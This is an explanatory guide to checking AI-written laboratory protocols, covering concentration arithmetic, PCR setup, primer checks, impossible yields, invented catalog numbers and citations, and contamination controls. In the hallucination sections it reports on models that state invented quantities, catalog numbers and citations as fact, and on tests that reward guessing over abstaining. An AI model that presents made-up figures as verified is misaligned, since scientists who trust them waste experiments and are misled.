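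Confusing the stock with the final concentration does more damage, and the layout of a recipe can encourage it. The 2023 recipe has "1×" in its title but lists the ingredients for the 10× stock. *Phosphate-Buffered Saline (PBS; 0.1 m, pH 7.4)* (2014) doesn't mention a stock at all. Its phosphates add up to 0.1 M (80.9 plus 19.0 mM), but it also contains 80 g of sodium chloride per litre, ten times the usual amount, and would shrivel living cells if used undiluted. A person or a model that copied either list without the dilution step would make the same mistake. Comparing the sodium chloride concentration with the usual 137 mM would catch it quickly.

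The formula doesn't cover pH. According to OpenWetWare's *UA Biophysics:Protocols:PBS*, the 10× stock has a pH of about 6.8, which rises to 7.4 on dilution, so a reading of 6.8 in the concentrate isn't a fault. OpenWetWare's main PBS page uses hydrochloric acid to bring the same concentrate to 7.4, but acid can't do that if the concentrate starts at 6.8. The 2023 recipe uses sodium hydroxide, a base, for its own concentrate.

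Confusing neighbouring units, such as mg and µg, changes an amount a thousandfold. People often use DAPI, the blue DNA dye in the staining protocol, at around 1 µg/ml. With a stock of 1 mg/ml, 1 ml of staining solution needs 1 µl of stock. If a model writes the final concentration as 1 mg/ml, C₁ equals C₂, and the formula gives 1 ml of undiluted stock. A result like this, or one that calls for more stock than the final volume, usually means that a unit or label is wrong. It helps to convert everything to the same unit before calculating.

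Percentages cause similar errors, as one experiment shows. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a scientist's description of a chemistry experiment into instructions for a liquid-handling robot. The system ran on two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. One test called for 500 µl samples containing 0 to 1% of an additive, which was supplied as a 1% solution. A 0.4% sample needs 2 µl of pure additive, and therefore 200 µl of the solution. GPT-4o treated the solution as if it were pure, which would put only 2 µl of it in the sample and give a concentration of 0.004%, a hundred times too weak. With o3-mini, which reasons step by step before it answers, the error in the amounts was 82% lower than with GPT-4o in one version of the system and 89% lower in another.

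Giving the model a calculator didn't always help. In another of the five experiments, the system had a tool for calculating the concentration of percentage solutions. For 28% ammonia, it entered the name as "ammonia", without the percentage, and so got the wrong concentration.

### Volumes that don't fit, and scaling up

Each reagent's share of the final volume is its final concentration divided by its stock concentration (C₂ ÷ C₁), and the shares can't add up to more than 1. In the New England Biolabs PCR recipe, the share is 0.1 for the 10× buffer, 0.02 each for the nucleotides and the two primers, and 0.005 for the enzyme. These add up to 0.165, or 8.25 µl of a 50 µl reaction, which leaves 41.75 µl for template and water.

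The volumes in a protocol can add up to more than the reaction volume even when every concentration is sensible. For example, 100 ng of template is a reasonable amount, but if the sample contains only 2 ng/µl, the template takes up all of a 50 µl reaction. Two 2× mixes also leave no room for a sample, because each takes up half the reaction. Models often list a volume for each reagent and then a total, so it is worth taking a few seconds to add up the column.

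Volumes can also be too small. Many laboratories keep primers at 100 µM, and a final 0.2 µM in 50 µl takes 0.1 µl of that stock, which is less than most people can pipette reliably. The protocol should include a tenfold dilution first, which raises the volume to 1 µl. New England Biolabs' 0.25 µl of enzyme is also hard to pipette accurately, so people prepare many reactions at once.

Suppose there are 24 samples, with 1 µl of template each. The experimenter combines everything except the template in one tube as a master mix, making about 10% extra to cover what sticks to the pipette tips. They therefore multiply each single-reaction amount by 26.4.

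| Component | One reaction | Master mix for 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 10× buffer | 5 µl | 132 µl |
| dNTPs | 1 µl | 26.4 µl |
| Forward primer | 1 µl | 26.4 µl |
| Reverse primer | 1 µl | 26.4 µl |
| Taq polymerase | 0.25 µl | 6.6 µl |
| Water | 40.75 µl | 1,075.8 µl |
| Total | 49 µl | 1,293.6 µl |

Each PCR tube then gets 49 µl of master mix and 1 µl of its own template. The enzyme volume is now easy to measure, and the total fits in a standard 1.5 ml tube, although a mix for 48 samples would not.

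A common mistake when scaling a protocol is to change only some of the quantities. If the water stays at the amount for 12 samples while everything else is scaled to 24, every reagent in the mix ends up about 1.7 times as concentrated as it should be. *LabCompiler* (2026), which tests how well models repair faulty protocols, inserts a similar fault in which the protocol prepares one number of samples and later uses reagents for another. Scaling up concentrations along with amounts is also wrong, because each of a hundred PCR tubes still needs 0.2 µM of each primer. The experimenter also can't run one big reaction instead, because a large volume heats and cools too slowly for the short steps.

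Dividing the amounts in a scaled recipe by the scaling factor shows whether they were scaled correctly. *PBS (10×; pH 7.4)* (2016) lists 320 g of sodium chloride, 8 g of potassium chloride, 57.6 g of disodium phosphate and 9.6 g of monopotassium phosphate for 4 litres. A quarter of each is 80, 2, 14.4 and 2.4 g, exactly the 10× amounts in the 2006 recipe.

### Temperatures and times

The right temperature or time depends on the particular enzyme, primer or cell, so no general formula gives it. The most common value is often right, which makes the exceptions easy to miss.

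In PCR, the temperature at which primers bind depends on their sequence. A rough rule for short primers estimates the melting temperature, at which half of the primer has come off the template, by adding 2 °C for each A or T and 4 °C for each G or C. The binding step commonly starts at about 5 °C below that. A 20-base primer with eight Gs and Cs melts at 12 × 2 + 8 × 4 = 56 °C, so the binding step should start at around 51 °C. A 20-base primer with twelve Gs and Cs melts at 64 °C, so the step should start at around 59 °C. A typical protocol temperature of 55 °C would be too hot for the first primer and too cool for the second. Such differences can matter. Lowering the temperature by 3 °C was one of three changes that turned a clean band into a smear in the yeast experiment described earlier. The rule ignores the salt in the buffer and the order of the bases, which primer-design software takes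 into account.

Both primers also have to work at the same temperature. If one melts at 48 °C and the other at 64 °C, an annealing temperature low enough for the first lets the second bind in the wrong places, and raising it enough to prevent that leaves the first unbound. Changing the temperature may not fix the protocol, and the experimenter probably needs new primers.

In *BenchBench-Cloning*, Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems to write protocols for building 50 DNA constructs, and ran each protocol in a simulator that stops at the first blocking error. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best but still failed in 365 of 500 attempts, and 246 of those failures were in primer design. Across all eight systems, primer design accounted for about 70% of failures. The systems often chose primers that were fine individually but couldn't work as a pair, because they stuck to each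 other or their binding temperatures were too far apart.

That 70% includes both temperature errors and faulty primers (ones that fold up on themselves, exceed a length limit or contain long runs of one base), and the paper doesn't count the two separately. Systems that chose PCR more often also had more chances to fail at it. The simulator applies fixed limits, but a real reaction outside them might still give some product.

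The enzyme matters as much as the primers because it determines the extension time. New England Biolabs recommends one minute per thousand bases for its Taq, so a 5,000-base product needs five minutes. Some engineered polymerases take 30 seconds per thousand or less. If a model's protocol gave Taq the faster enzyme's two and a half minutes, the reaction would probably yield little or no full-length product. But these rules leave some margin. The yeast gene needs just over two minutes by New England Biolabs' rule, yet the teaching protocol, which used Taq from another supplier, produced a clean band with 60 seconds.

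Errors in the opening step of PCR do more harm. Thirty seconds at 95 °C is enough for ordinary Taq, but some "hot start" versions have a chemical block that takes about ten minutes of heating to remove. After only 30 seconds, little of the enzyme is active. More becomes active during the hot step of each cycle, but the reaction starts late and may make too little product in the usual number of cycles. Many enzymes that cut DNA work best at 37 °C, so that is the natural guess, but SmaI, a common one, works best at 25 °C.

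One of the errors that *LabCompiler* inserts changes an incubation temperature from 37 °C to 4 °C. This is clearly wrong for most enzyme reactions, but it may be right for an antibody, because many laboratories leave the primary antibody on the cells overnight at 4 °C instead of for an hour at room temperature. The time has to suit the temperature, so a protocol that incubates the antibody for only an hour at 4 °C is likely to give a faint image.

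The force in a centrifuge, in multiples of gravity (*g*), is 0.00001118 × *r* × rpm², where *r* is the rotor's radius in centimetres and rpm is its speed in revolutions per minute. Collecting cultured cells at 300 *g* in a rotor with a 15 cm radius therefore requires about 1,340 rpm. If a model writes "300 rpm" instead, the force is only 15 *g*, and many of the cells will stay in the liquid and be discarded with it. *BioMARS* (2025), which describes a robot that grows cells from model-written protocols, reports centrifugation errors in a protocol for freezing human blood-vessel cells. A separate checking module corrected them.

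Some values also go out of date. The course page *Protocol design* describes an AI system that recommended an older version of a single-cell RNA sequencing kit. The newer version needs different reagent volumes and a different number of cells, so using the old values with it would reduce the number of cells captured. Recalculating the values won't reveal this kind of error, so the reader has to check the current manual.

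A model may leave out a condition if nobody specifies it. Panapitiya and colleagues withheld some values from their descriptions. The system omitted a necessary step of cooling to 25 °C about half the time when the description didn't mention it, and almost never when it did.

### How much product is possible

Protocols often state a yield. A reader can check whether that yield is possible without knowing how efficient the reaction is, because the product can't contain more material than went into the tube.

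A 50 µl PCR with 200 µM of each of the four nucleotides contains 50 × 10⁻⁶ litres × 200 × 10⁻⁶ moles per litre, or 10 nanomoles (nmol), of each, and 40 nmol in all. A base pair weighs about 650 g/mol, so one nucleotide in DNA weighs about 325 g/mol, and 40 nmol can make at most about 13 µg of DNA. If a protocol gives a yield of 50 µg for this reaction, the figure is impossible, because that much DNA would need about 154 nmol of nucleotides, nearly four times what the tube contains.

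The maximum yield is often lower. Nucleotides run out unevenly if the DNA contains more of some than others. When A and T each make up 30% of the product, they run out after 33 nmol of nucleotides have been incorporated, which is about 11 µg of DNA. Primers also limit the yield, because every double-stranded product contains one of each. At 0.2 µM, the tube holds 10 pmol of each primer, enough for at most 10 pmol of product. That amount weighs 6.5 ng per base pair of length, or 3.3 µg for a product of 500 base pairs. A promised yield of 8 µg would therefore be impossible, even though it is below the nucleotide limit. The two limits are equal at about 2,000 base pairs, and for longer products the nucleotides run out first.

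The number of cycles also limits the yield, since each cycle can at most double the DNA. One nanogram of yeast DNA contains about 77,000 copies of the genome. After 20 perfect doublings, the 2,098-base-pair yeast product would weigh 0.18 µg. After 30, it would weigh 187 µg, far more than the available nucleotides could form, so the doubling must stop well before then.

Real yields are lower than any of these figures, commonly a microgram or a few. Copying is imperfect, and small losses compound. If each cycle multiplies the DNA by 1.9 instead of 2, 30 cycles produce only about a fifth as much. As the product builds up, its strands also pair with each other before the primers can bind, and repeated heating gradually destroys the enzyme. Cleaning up the DNA loses some more. The promised 10 µg of yeast product is therefore theoretically possible, but no experienced biologist would plan on getting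 that much.

A measured yield above the ceiling is usually a measurement error. Laboratories often estimate DNA from how much ultraviolet light a sample absorbs, but unused nucleotides absorb it too. An unpurified reaction like this one would read as roughly 20 µg of DNA before any copying had occurred. Accepting that reading as the yield would be the kind of mistake that Singhal reported in models.

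Other procedures have similar limits on yield. A purification column that can bind 20 µg of DNA can't yield 50 µg, however much is loaded. One million cultured cells that divide once a day can become at most eight million in three days, so a protocol that needs twenty million by then has to start with more.

### How often models get numbers wrong

The most direct measurement comes from Panapitiya and colleagues, who compared the amount of each chemical in each vial with an expert's version. They divided the typical error by the range between the smallest and largest correct amounts. In one of the harder experiments, the simplest version of the system, a single GPT-4o agent, had an error of 0.25. Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini lowered it to 0.10. The best version, in which several o3-mini agents divided the work and checked the result, averaged about 0.03 over all five experiments.

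In the single-agent versions, switching from GPT-4o to o3-mini reduced the average error in amounts by 75%, but the score for including the correct steps only rose from 0.785 to 0.814. GPT-4o mostly chose the right steps but got the quantities wrong, so a protocol that reads well can still contain wrong numbers. The experiments were in chemistry, and the models had a description to work from. Newer models presumably calculate better, but they may still misidentify the salt or stock a protocol refers to.

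Evidence from biology is more limited. *PRISM* (2026) found faulty reagent volumes among the errors in PCR plans from five models. In *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice*, human raters gave an average score of 4.1 out of 5 to protocols that a model wrote from laboratory videos. That score combines accuracy with completeness, safety, order and formatting, so a protocol with a single thousandfold error could still score well. Only 6 of the 149 tasks in BenchBench-Protocol are mainly about calculation, too few to conclude much about it. *QCBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 350 quantitative chemistry problems and found that they did worse as the problems became more complex, but solving a set problem isn't the same as writing a protocol.

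Nobody appears to have published a count of impossible yields in model-written protocols, so their frequency is unknown. Measuring it would be fairly easy for PCR, because a program could calculate the maximum yield from the amounts in the protocol, without a reference version.

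## Verifying that the reagents, catalog numbers and sequences exist

A protocol with every step and correct arithmetic can still call for an antibody that nobody sells or a primer that matches nothing in the sample. Rereading won't reveal this, because an invented catalog number looks just like a real one. The reader has to look up the number and check which product it belongs to, since a real number can belong to the wrong product.

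The table shows five faults that a lookup can reveal. The examples use the mouse antibody against tubulin from the staining protocol.

| Fault | Example | What the lookup finds |
|---|---|---|
| The product does not exist | An antibody from a company that makes only enzymes | Nothing under the number or the name |
| Real product, wrong number | Two digits are swapped | Nothing under the number, but the name leads to the product |
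| Real number, different product | The number belongs to a rabbit antibody against tubulin | A product page with the wrong host animal |
| Real product, unsuited to the use | The antibody binds only unfolded tubulin, so it fails in fixed cells | A data sheet that doesn't list cell staining |
| The cited source lacks the procedure | The paper is about tubulin, but nobody in it stained any cells | A real paper without the method |

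A product that doesn't exist does little harm, because the order fails before the experiment starts. The rabbit antibody is worse, because it arrives and looks normal, and the mismatch with the secondary antibody described earlier only shows up as a failed stain. (A "blocking buffer" without a recipe is a different problem, an omission.)

### How a model produces a number with nothing behind it

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of hallucination that fits catalog numbers well. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It learns recurring patterns such as spelling, but facts that appear only once, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern. The format of a catalog number, say a letter and four digits, recurs thousands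 of times, but the link between one number and one antibody is arbitrary and may appear once or never.

Kalai and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove a lower limit on such errors by comparing writing an answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. A model can act as a judge if one counts an answer as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible wrong answers. The test contains valid and wrong answers in equal shares. With *V* possible valid answers, the result is:

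error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − *V*/*E* − *δ*

The last term, *δ*, is small when the model's probabilities match how often things occur in its training text. Suppose one of 10,000 possible numbers is right and the model has learned only the format. It gives each number a probability of 1 in 10,000. This is just below the threshold of 1 in 9,999, so the model classifies every number as invalid and gets the valid half of the test wrong. Here *δ* is zero, and its error rate when writing a number is at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/9,999, or 99.99%.

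In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that a language model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. By that reasoning, a model is more likely to be right about a popular enzyme than about a rarely used antibody.

Later training reduces these errors, but the usual tests reward guessing. On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, yet it got slightly more right than GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. In a protocol, declining would mean leaving the catalog number blank.

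Kalai and colleagues also had four models answer each question twice and withheld the answer if the two versions differed. This reduced false answers but also withheld some correct ones. A scientist can do something similar by asking for a catalog number in two separate chats. If the numbers differ, at least one is wrong, but matching numbers don't prove much because a model can repeat a mistake.

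### What web search changes

With web search, a model can copy a catalog number from a supplier's page instead of predicting it. That should prevent many invented numbers, but the model may still open the wrong page, or find nothing and guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends its analysis to models that search. A survey, *Artificial Intelligence agents for biological research*, similarly concludes, on practical grounds, that searching helps only partly because most systems lack several levels of verification.

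*PEN-STACK* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) tested software that enforces the rule. Three models were given 40 goals in genome design, each requiring six quantities that only a specialised program can calculate. Without the programs, the models invented between 97.1% and 100% of the 240 quantities. An instruction not to invent anything reduced the number of invented quantities to zero for the two larger models and five for the smallest. With the programs available, none of the models invented a quantity, but the two larger ones obtained only 81% and 84% of what they needed, and the smallest 27%.

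Ali and colleagues counted any figure stated as fact without a calculation as invented, even if it happened to be right. None of these figures were catalog numbers, but their software applies a similar rule to the names of cell lines. It looks each one up in a registry and leaves the field empty if it finds no match. An empty field is more useful than a plausible number because the reader knows what to look up.

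### Looking up a reagent

The best place to check a catalog number is the supplier's website, since a general search engine may return near matches. The reader enters the number and compares the product's name, host animal and form with those in the protocol. If only the end of the number differs, the difference is often just the pack size. If the number returns no result, searching by name will show whether the product is sold under another number. If that also fails, the supplier may have discontinued the product, so it is worth searching older papers before concluding that the model invented it.

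The next document to check is the data sheet, which for the tubulin antibody should list mouse as the host, human among the species recognised, and staining of fixed cells among the uses. An antibody that works on proteins spread out on a membrane may fail in a fixed cell, where its target is folded or hidden. For enzymes, the buffer also matters. Suppliers may sell the same Taq under several catalog numbers, and if the protocol gives the number for a version without magnesium, the PCR described earlier would fail unless the protocol adds some.

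Even a suitable data sheet doesn't guarantee that the antibody works. *Better antibodies, better science* (Duchêne, 2026) describes a study by Biddle and colleagues that used independent tests of 614 commercial antibodies. Of these, 97 (about 16%) failed under every condition tested, yet the team analysed 785 publications that had used the failed antibodies. A model that recommends an antibody because it is common in the literature could therefore recommend one that doesn't work, even though every identifier is correct. Duchêne warns that AI search tools don't exclude findings that rely on such antibodies. The tests came from YCharOS, a project that tries antibodies on cells lacking the target protein, where any signal must come from something else. Its published results are worth checking when they cover the recommended antibody.

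An antibody may also have a Research Resource Identifier (RRID), a permanent identifier that begins with "AB_" and leads to an entry in a public antibody registry. The entry lists the antibody's supplier and catalog number, and remains useful if the supplier later changes the number. The reader should look up the RRID, because a model can invent one as easily as a catalog number. In *Use as Directed?* (2025), a comparison of software that checks published papers, reviewers record whether a material has an RRID. Checking only that an RRID is present would not catch an invented one. A registry entry confirms that the antibody exists but doesn't show that it works.

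### Opening the cited protocol

Models often cite a paper for a procedure, and the citation details can be wrong even when the paper is real. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts examined a model's answers about scholarly papers. The model gave the wrong authors, journals and DOIs (permanent identifiers) for real papers, and cited page 13 of a 10-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables. The experts rarely noticed these errors unaided, and one did only because the model got that expert's name wrong. Once they had a list of error types to look for, five found false citation details.

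Software can do part of this check. A review of biomedical papers, reported in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, used software to search four databases for references. The software classified a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of them, and as a reference error if it existed but had the wrong identifier. About 9% of the software's reports were mistaken, so a person still needs to confirm them.

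A cited paper may exist but not contain the procedure. BLOPIG's blog post *Pitfalls of AI-Generated Reviews* describes a review article that cited a real paper on making proteins in plants to support a statement about animal studies. The review cited the same paper correctly elsewhere. To check a protocol, the reader has to find the procedure in the cited paper's methods section and compare the amounts and conditions. If the method refers to an earlier paper, the reader has to check that one too.

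Some systems make it easier to compare a protocol with its source. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026) describes one that confirms it has the right document and stores the source sentences with each step. A person then reviews the protocol before anyone uses it in the laboratory. The stored sentences show where a step came from, but the source itself may be wrong.

### Aligning primers with the template

A primer designed for one experiment isn't listed in any supplier's catalog, so the reader has to compare its sequence with the template. The two strands of DNA run in opposite directions, with A pairing with T and C with G. By convention, one strand is written out, from its 5′ end to its 3′ end. The forward primer is identical to the start of the region to be amplified on that strand. The reverse primer is the reverse complement of the end of the region, which is the sequence read backwards with each base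 replaced by its partner.

The template below is made up, and much shorter than most real ones.

| | Sequence, 5′ to 3′ |
|---|---|
| Template | ATGGCTTACG ACTGGAACCT GATCCGTTAG CATCTCGTGA TAGGATACGC AAGTGTCTGA |
| Forward primer | ATGGCTTACGACTGGAAC |
| Reverse primer | TCAGACACTTGCGTATCC |

The forward primer matches the first 18 bases. To check the reverse primer, the reader takes the last 18 bases of the template, GGATACGCAAGTGTCTGA, and reads them backwards to get AGTCTGTGAACGCATAGG. Swapping each base for its partner gives TCAGACACTTGCGTATCC, which matches the reverse primer. The primers span bases 1 to 60, so the product should be 60 base pairs long. If the protocol states a different length, the primers or the template must be wrong. Each primer contains nine Gs and Cs, so the rough rule from the previous section gives both a melting temperature of 54 °C.

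Small slips in these sequences have very different effects:

| Faulty primer | The slip | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| GGATACGCAAGTGTCTGA | Reverse primer copied directly from the template | Both primers point the same way, so the DNA doesn't double |
| AGTCTGTGAACGCATAGG | Reverse primer reversed, but bases not swapped | The primer has no matching site |
| ATGGCTTACGACTGGAAA | Last base of the forward primer changed from C to A | The primer binds, but the enzyme may not extend it |

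A plain text search finds all 18 bases of the first faulty primer in the template, so the primer looks perfect. The same search misses the correct reverse primer, which alignment software would find because it searches both strands. In the last example, the error matters because it is at the primer's 3′ end, where the enzyme adds new bases. A wrong base at the 5′ end would usually do little harm.

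Software can also search the whole genome for other places where the primers might bind. There are about 69 billion possible 18-base sequences, so if the human genome were random, an invented 18-base primer would have roughly a 9% chance of an exact match anywhere in it. A missing match is therefore a strong warning, though some real primers also lack one. Primers for cloning often have extra bases at the 5′ end that aren't supposed to match, and a primer designed from a gene's RNA may span a join that doesn't exist in the DNA.

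Using a program to compare DNA sequences letter by letter is safer than asking a model to do it. *GenomeQA* (2026) examined 200 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro about DNA sequences. In some, the model had lost track of individual letters and cited as evidence a short sequence that wasn't in the DNA.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of biology tasks that includes primer design. Because many different primers can be correct, the test runs a simulated PCR with the model's primers instead of comparing them with a single reference answer. Primers that yield a product in the simulation may still fail to yield one in a real reaction.

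### Reconstructing sequencing protocols

Even with the right documents, models have trouble getting every sequence right. Poon, Goneos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding*, using protocols for single-cell sequencing. These protocols attach primers, barcodes and other short synthetic sequences to DNA so that a machine can read it and software can tell which cell it came from. The systems received the protocol documents but no web access, and had to reconstruct the final DNA structure, the synthetic sequences used, and every intermediate molecule.

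In the first part of the study, three models each reconstructed the final structure for 20 protocols and got three to five exactly right. Poon and colleagues later analysed 100 reconstructions in more detail, covering ten protocols and ten systems. They recorded which kinds of disagreement each one contained.

| Disagreement with the reference | Reconstructions, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information missing that the documents contain | 88 |
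| Content added that the documents do not support | 77 |
| Wrong operation, or right operation on the wrong molecule | 24 |
| Wrong strand or orientation | 8 |

All 100 also differed from the reference in the structure of some intermediate molecule and in how the steps were connected. These figures count disagreements with a single canonical reconstruction, and nobody tested the reconstructions at the bench. A system could lose marks for describing a chemically valid step in more detail. An "unsupported" addition might be true but absent from the documents, so 77 isn't a count of invented reagents. A reconstruction with one disagreement also counts the same as one with twenty. The figures do suggest that the systems got the operations right much more often than they gave a complete list of materials.

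The reference had also needed correction. Poon and colleagues built it from a public collection of protocols curated by people, and an audit confirmed 69 problems, 54 of them curators' mistakes. Some of the original documents were wrong too. One listed a 57-base primer, although the final structure in the same document required 58 bases, with an extra A at the start.

Converting a document to text can also introduce errors. In a sample of protocols containing 80 sequences, four methods of obtaining the text preserved every sequence, but optical character recognition, which reads letters from an image, preserved only 71. It made errors in runs of the same letter, such as GGGGGG.

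Another experiment compared reading the documents with relying on memory. When the three models received only the protocol's name, the average similarity of their final structures to the reference rose from 56–60% to 75–81%, but the number of exact reconstructions fell from 13 to 8 out of 60. Only one model's gain was statistically significant, and Poon and colleagues don't claim to have shown memorisation. High similarity isn't enough for a primer, since the forward primer with the wrong last base would still score 94% on the same measure.

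### Errors in designed constructs

BenchBench-Cloning, the cloning test described earlier, uses a shared inventory of real DNA sequences, which removes some of the uncertainty about materials. The systems still combined real materials in ways that couldn't work. Some bacteria add small chemical marks to their DNA that stop certain enzymes from cutting it, and Sivakumar and colleagues found protocols that called for those enzymes on DNA from such bacteria.

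The test also includes 15 tasks in which the system has to decide what to build. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, passing 42.7% of its attempts. Some submissions cited sources that nobody could trace, used one identifier for two different sequences, omitted the primer table, or included DNA fragments that none of the listed reactions would produce. A scientist couldn't order the materials from such a plan even if the final sequence was correct.

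Some of these failures were record-keeping faults. In 27 of 600 attempts, a design that the automatic checks had rejected passed after reviewers rewrote the record without changing its content, or confirmed the construction in another way. Incomplete designs caused more failures. In one task, two related constructs contained the same kind of unwanted sequence. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol removed it from the first in every attempt, but none of the eight systems ever corrected the second. In another task, 38 of 39 submissions had four constructs right, but all 39 omitted the fifth, a control needed to interpret the result.

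### How common invented materials are

No published study seems to count how often models invent catalog numbers, antibodies or protocol citations in the protocols they write. The closest figure for names comes from *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, which asked 57 models to classify made-up bacterial species. The models could answer "NA" for species they didn't know, but 33.6% of the 11,399 responses gave a classification anyway. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 92% between models, so the overall figure is a poor guide to any particular model. The test also supplied the false names, whereas a model writing a protocol would have to invent them.

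According to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, researchers found about four fabricated references per 10,000 published biomedical papers in 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. They suspect language models, but don't rule out other causes such as companies that sell fake papers. The figures cover all kinds of references, and they come from papers that had already been through authors, editors and usually reviewers, while a protocol straight from a chatbot has had none of those checks.

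## Checking contamination control and experimental controls

Checking that each step has what it needs will reveal a missing detergent but not a missing control, because no later step uses the control. If a PCR protocol omits the no-template tube, the remaining steps still follow from one another, the volumes still fit and every reagent still exists. The same check also overlooks most missing precautions against contamination. An experiment done without filter tips still runs and usually gives the right answer.

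The reader therefore has to ask what else could have produced the result and look for a control that would rule that out. In the staining protocol, green cells may contain tubulin, or the secondary antibody may be sticking to everything. A coverslip stained without the primary antibody shows which explanation is right. If staining for a less familiar protein produces no green, the cells may not contain it, or the protocol may have left out the detergent step. A second coverslip stained for tubulin, which all human cells have, can distinguish these explanations because it will also be dark if the procedure has failed.

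Published methods often leave all this unstated. The New England Biolabs sheet lists no controls, and research papers often omit them too. *Reproductive tract and follicular fluid microbiota and probiotic interventions in IVF/ICSI outcomes*, a systematic review, covers 40 studies of bacterial DNA. Many of them used samples that contain very little of it, so stray DNA from a reagent can swamp the real signal. Only 11 of the 40 reported a negative control, and six reported an extraction blank, an empty sample that goes through DNA extraction with the real ones. Some of the others may have run these controls without mentioning them, but a language model learns from what was written down, and its training data presumably includes many methods without blanks.

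### Sterile handling in cell culture

The warm, sugary medium that feeds human cells also feeds bacteria and fungi. A bacterium that divides every 30 minutes goes through 48 generations in a day, while a human cell may divide only once. Laboratory workers therefore open bottles and dishes only in a cabinet with filtered air, wipe everything with 70% ethanol before putting it in the cabinet, and use sterile medium and pipettes. The instruction "Replace the medium" omits these precautions, so the reader has to know them from training.

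Ordinary bacterial contamination ruins the cells but rarely misleads anyone, because the medium turns cloudy within a day or two. Mycoplasma are more troublesome because these tiny bacteria leave the medium clear. They also have no cell wall, so penicillin, which attacks the wall, doesn't kill them. They can change how the cells grow and which genes the cells use, and the experimenter may attribute the change to the treatment. A dish of medium without cells, kept in the same incubator, will reveal a contaminated bottle of medium, but detecting mycoplasma requires a separate test.

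Another human cell line can also contaminate a culture, usually through a shared pipette or bottle. Suppose one cell in 10,000 is a contaminant that divides every 18 hours, while the original cells divide every 36. The ratio of contaminants to original cells doubles every 36 hours, so contaminants make up half the culture after about 20 days. The culture looks healthy throughout. A protocol that runs for weeks should therefore require handling one line at a time, with separate bottles, and checking the cells' identity from their DNA.

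### A nanolitre of old PCR product

The product of one PCR is a perfect template for the next, so traces of it can contaminate later reactions. Quantitative PCR (qPCR) shows how little contamination is enough to affect a result. The machine measures a dye that glows when it binds double-stranded DNA, and it reports the cycle at which the glow crosses a threshold, called the Cq. More starting copies give a lower Cq. With perfect doubling, *N* copies reach the threshold log₂*N* cycles before a single copy would. The example below assumes that a single copy takes 38 cycles.

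A laboratory is using qPCR to find out which of its human cell cultures carry the GFP gene. Each well contains 10 ng of DNA, the amount in about 1,500 cells, so a culture with one GFP gene per cell supplies about 1,500 copies and gives a Cq of 27.4. A culture without the gene should give no signal. The week before, someone used ordinary PCR to copy a 1,000-base-pair stretch of DNA containing the gene, then opened the tubes to run a gel.

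Each of those 50 µl reactions held 1 µg of product, which at 650 g/mol per base pair is 1.54 picomoles, or about 930 billion copies. A one-nanolitre droplet of the reaction, an eighth of a millimetre across, carries about 19 million copies.

If that droplet lands in a well whose culture lacks the gene, the well gives a Cq of 13.9. An experienced scientist would probably be suspicious of this value, because it corresponds to about 12,000 times as many copies as in a well whose culture has the gene. A ten-thousandth of the droplet would be harder to notice, because it carries about 1,900 copies and gives a Cq of 27.1, which looks just like a genuine positive.

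The old product may also contaminate a reagent that every well shares. The table shows what happens if a nanolitre of it, or a thousandth of that (a picolitre), falls into the 1 ml tube of water used for the whole plate. Each sample well gets 7 µl of this water. The no-template control gets 9 µl because it has water in place of DNA.

| Well | Cq with clean water | Cq with a nanolitre in the water | Cq with a picolitre in the water |
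|---|---|---|---|
| Culture with the gene | 27.4 | 21.0 | 27.3 |
| Culture without the gene | No signal | 21.0 | 31.0 |
| Positive control, DNA from cells known to carry the gene | 27.4 | 21.0 | 27.3 |
| No-template control | No signal | 20.7 | 30.6 |

The bottom row reveals the fault in both cases, since a well without template shouldn't contain the gene. If a model wrote the protocol and left that row out, the results with a nanolitre in the water would show every culture positive, a working positive control and strong signals. To a laboratory trying to put GFP into these cells, the experiment would appear to have succeeded. A careful reader could still object that 130,000 copies from 1,500 cells is more than 80 per cell.

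With a picolitre of the contaminant in the water, even that objection no longer applies. The culture without the gene reads 31.0, as it would if about one cell in twelve carried the gene. That result is believable, and someone might spend weeks trying to explain it. Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because every repeat uses the same water. Checking the product's identity doesn't help either, because the contaminant produces the same product.

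A no-template control won't detect a splash into one sample well. The best way to catch that is to run each sample in triplicate and check whether one well differs from the other two. The control can also miss very light contamination. If the reagents carry an average of half a copy per well, a single no-template control stays blank 61% of the time, while three all stay blank only 22% of the time. A late signal in the control may also have a harmless cause, since primers sometimes copy each other.

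The positive control guards against the opposite mistake. Without it, a plate with no signal could mean either that no culture has the gene or that the enzyme was inactive. But it also brings a concentrated source of the target to the bench, which can contaminate other samples. *The detection of melanoma cells in peripheral blood* (1995) describes how the experimenters, after adding the positive control, changed the tip and made a dummy pipetting movement in a negative control to find out whether the pipette itself was carrying DNA.

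### Keeping old product out

Labs usually prevent contamination by keeping finished PCR products away from where they set up new reactions. *Best practices for generating and analyzing 16S rRNA amplicon data*, a guide for researchers who study coral bacteria, recommends setting up reactions in a cabinet with ultraviolet light and using a separate room for amplification and its products. People and materials should move in one direction only. This needn't be expensive. *Extraction-free LAMP-LFD assay for early diagnosis of congenital Chagas disease*, which uses a similar DNA-copying method, reports that two simple, separate rooms are enough.

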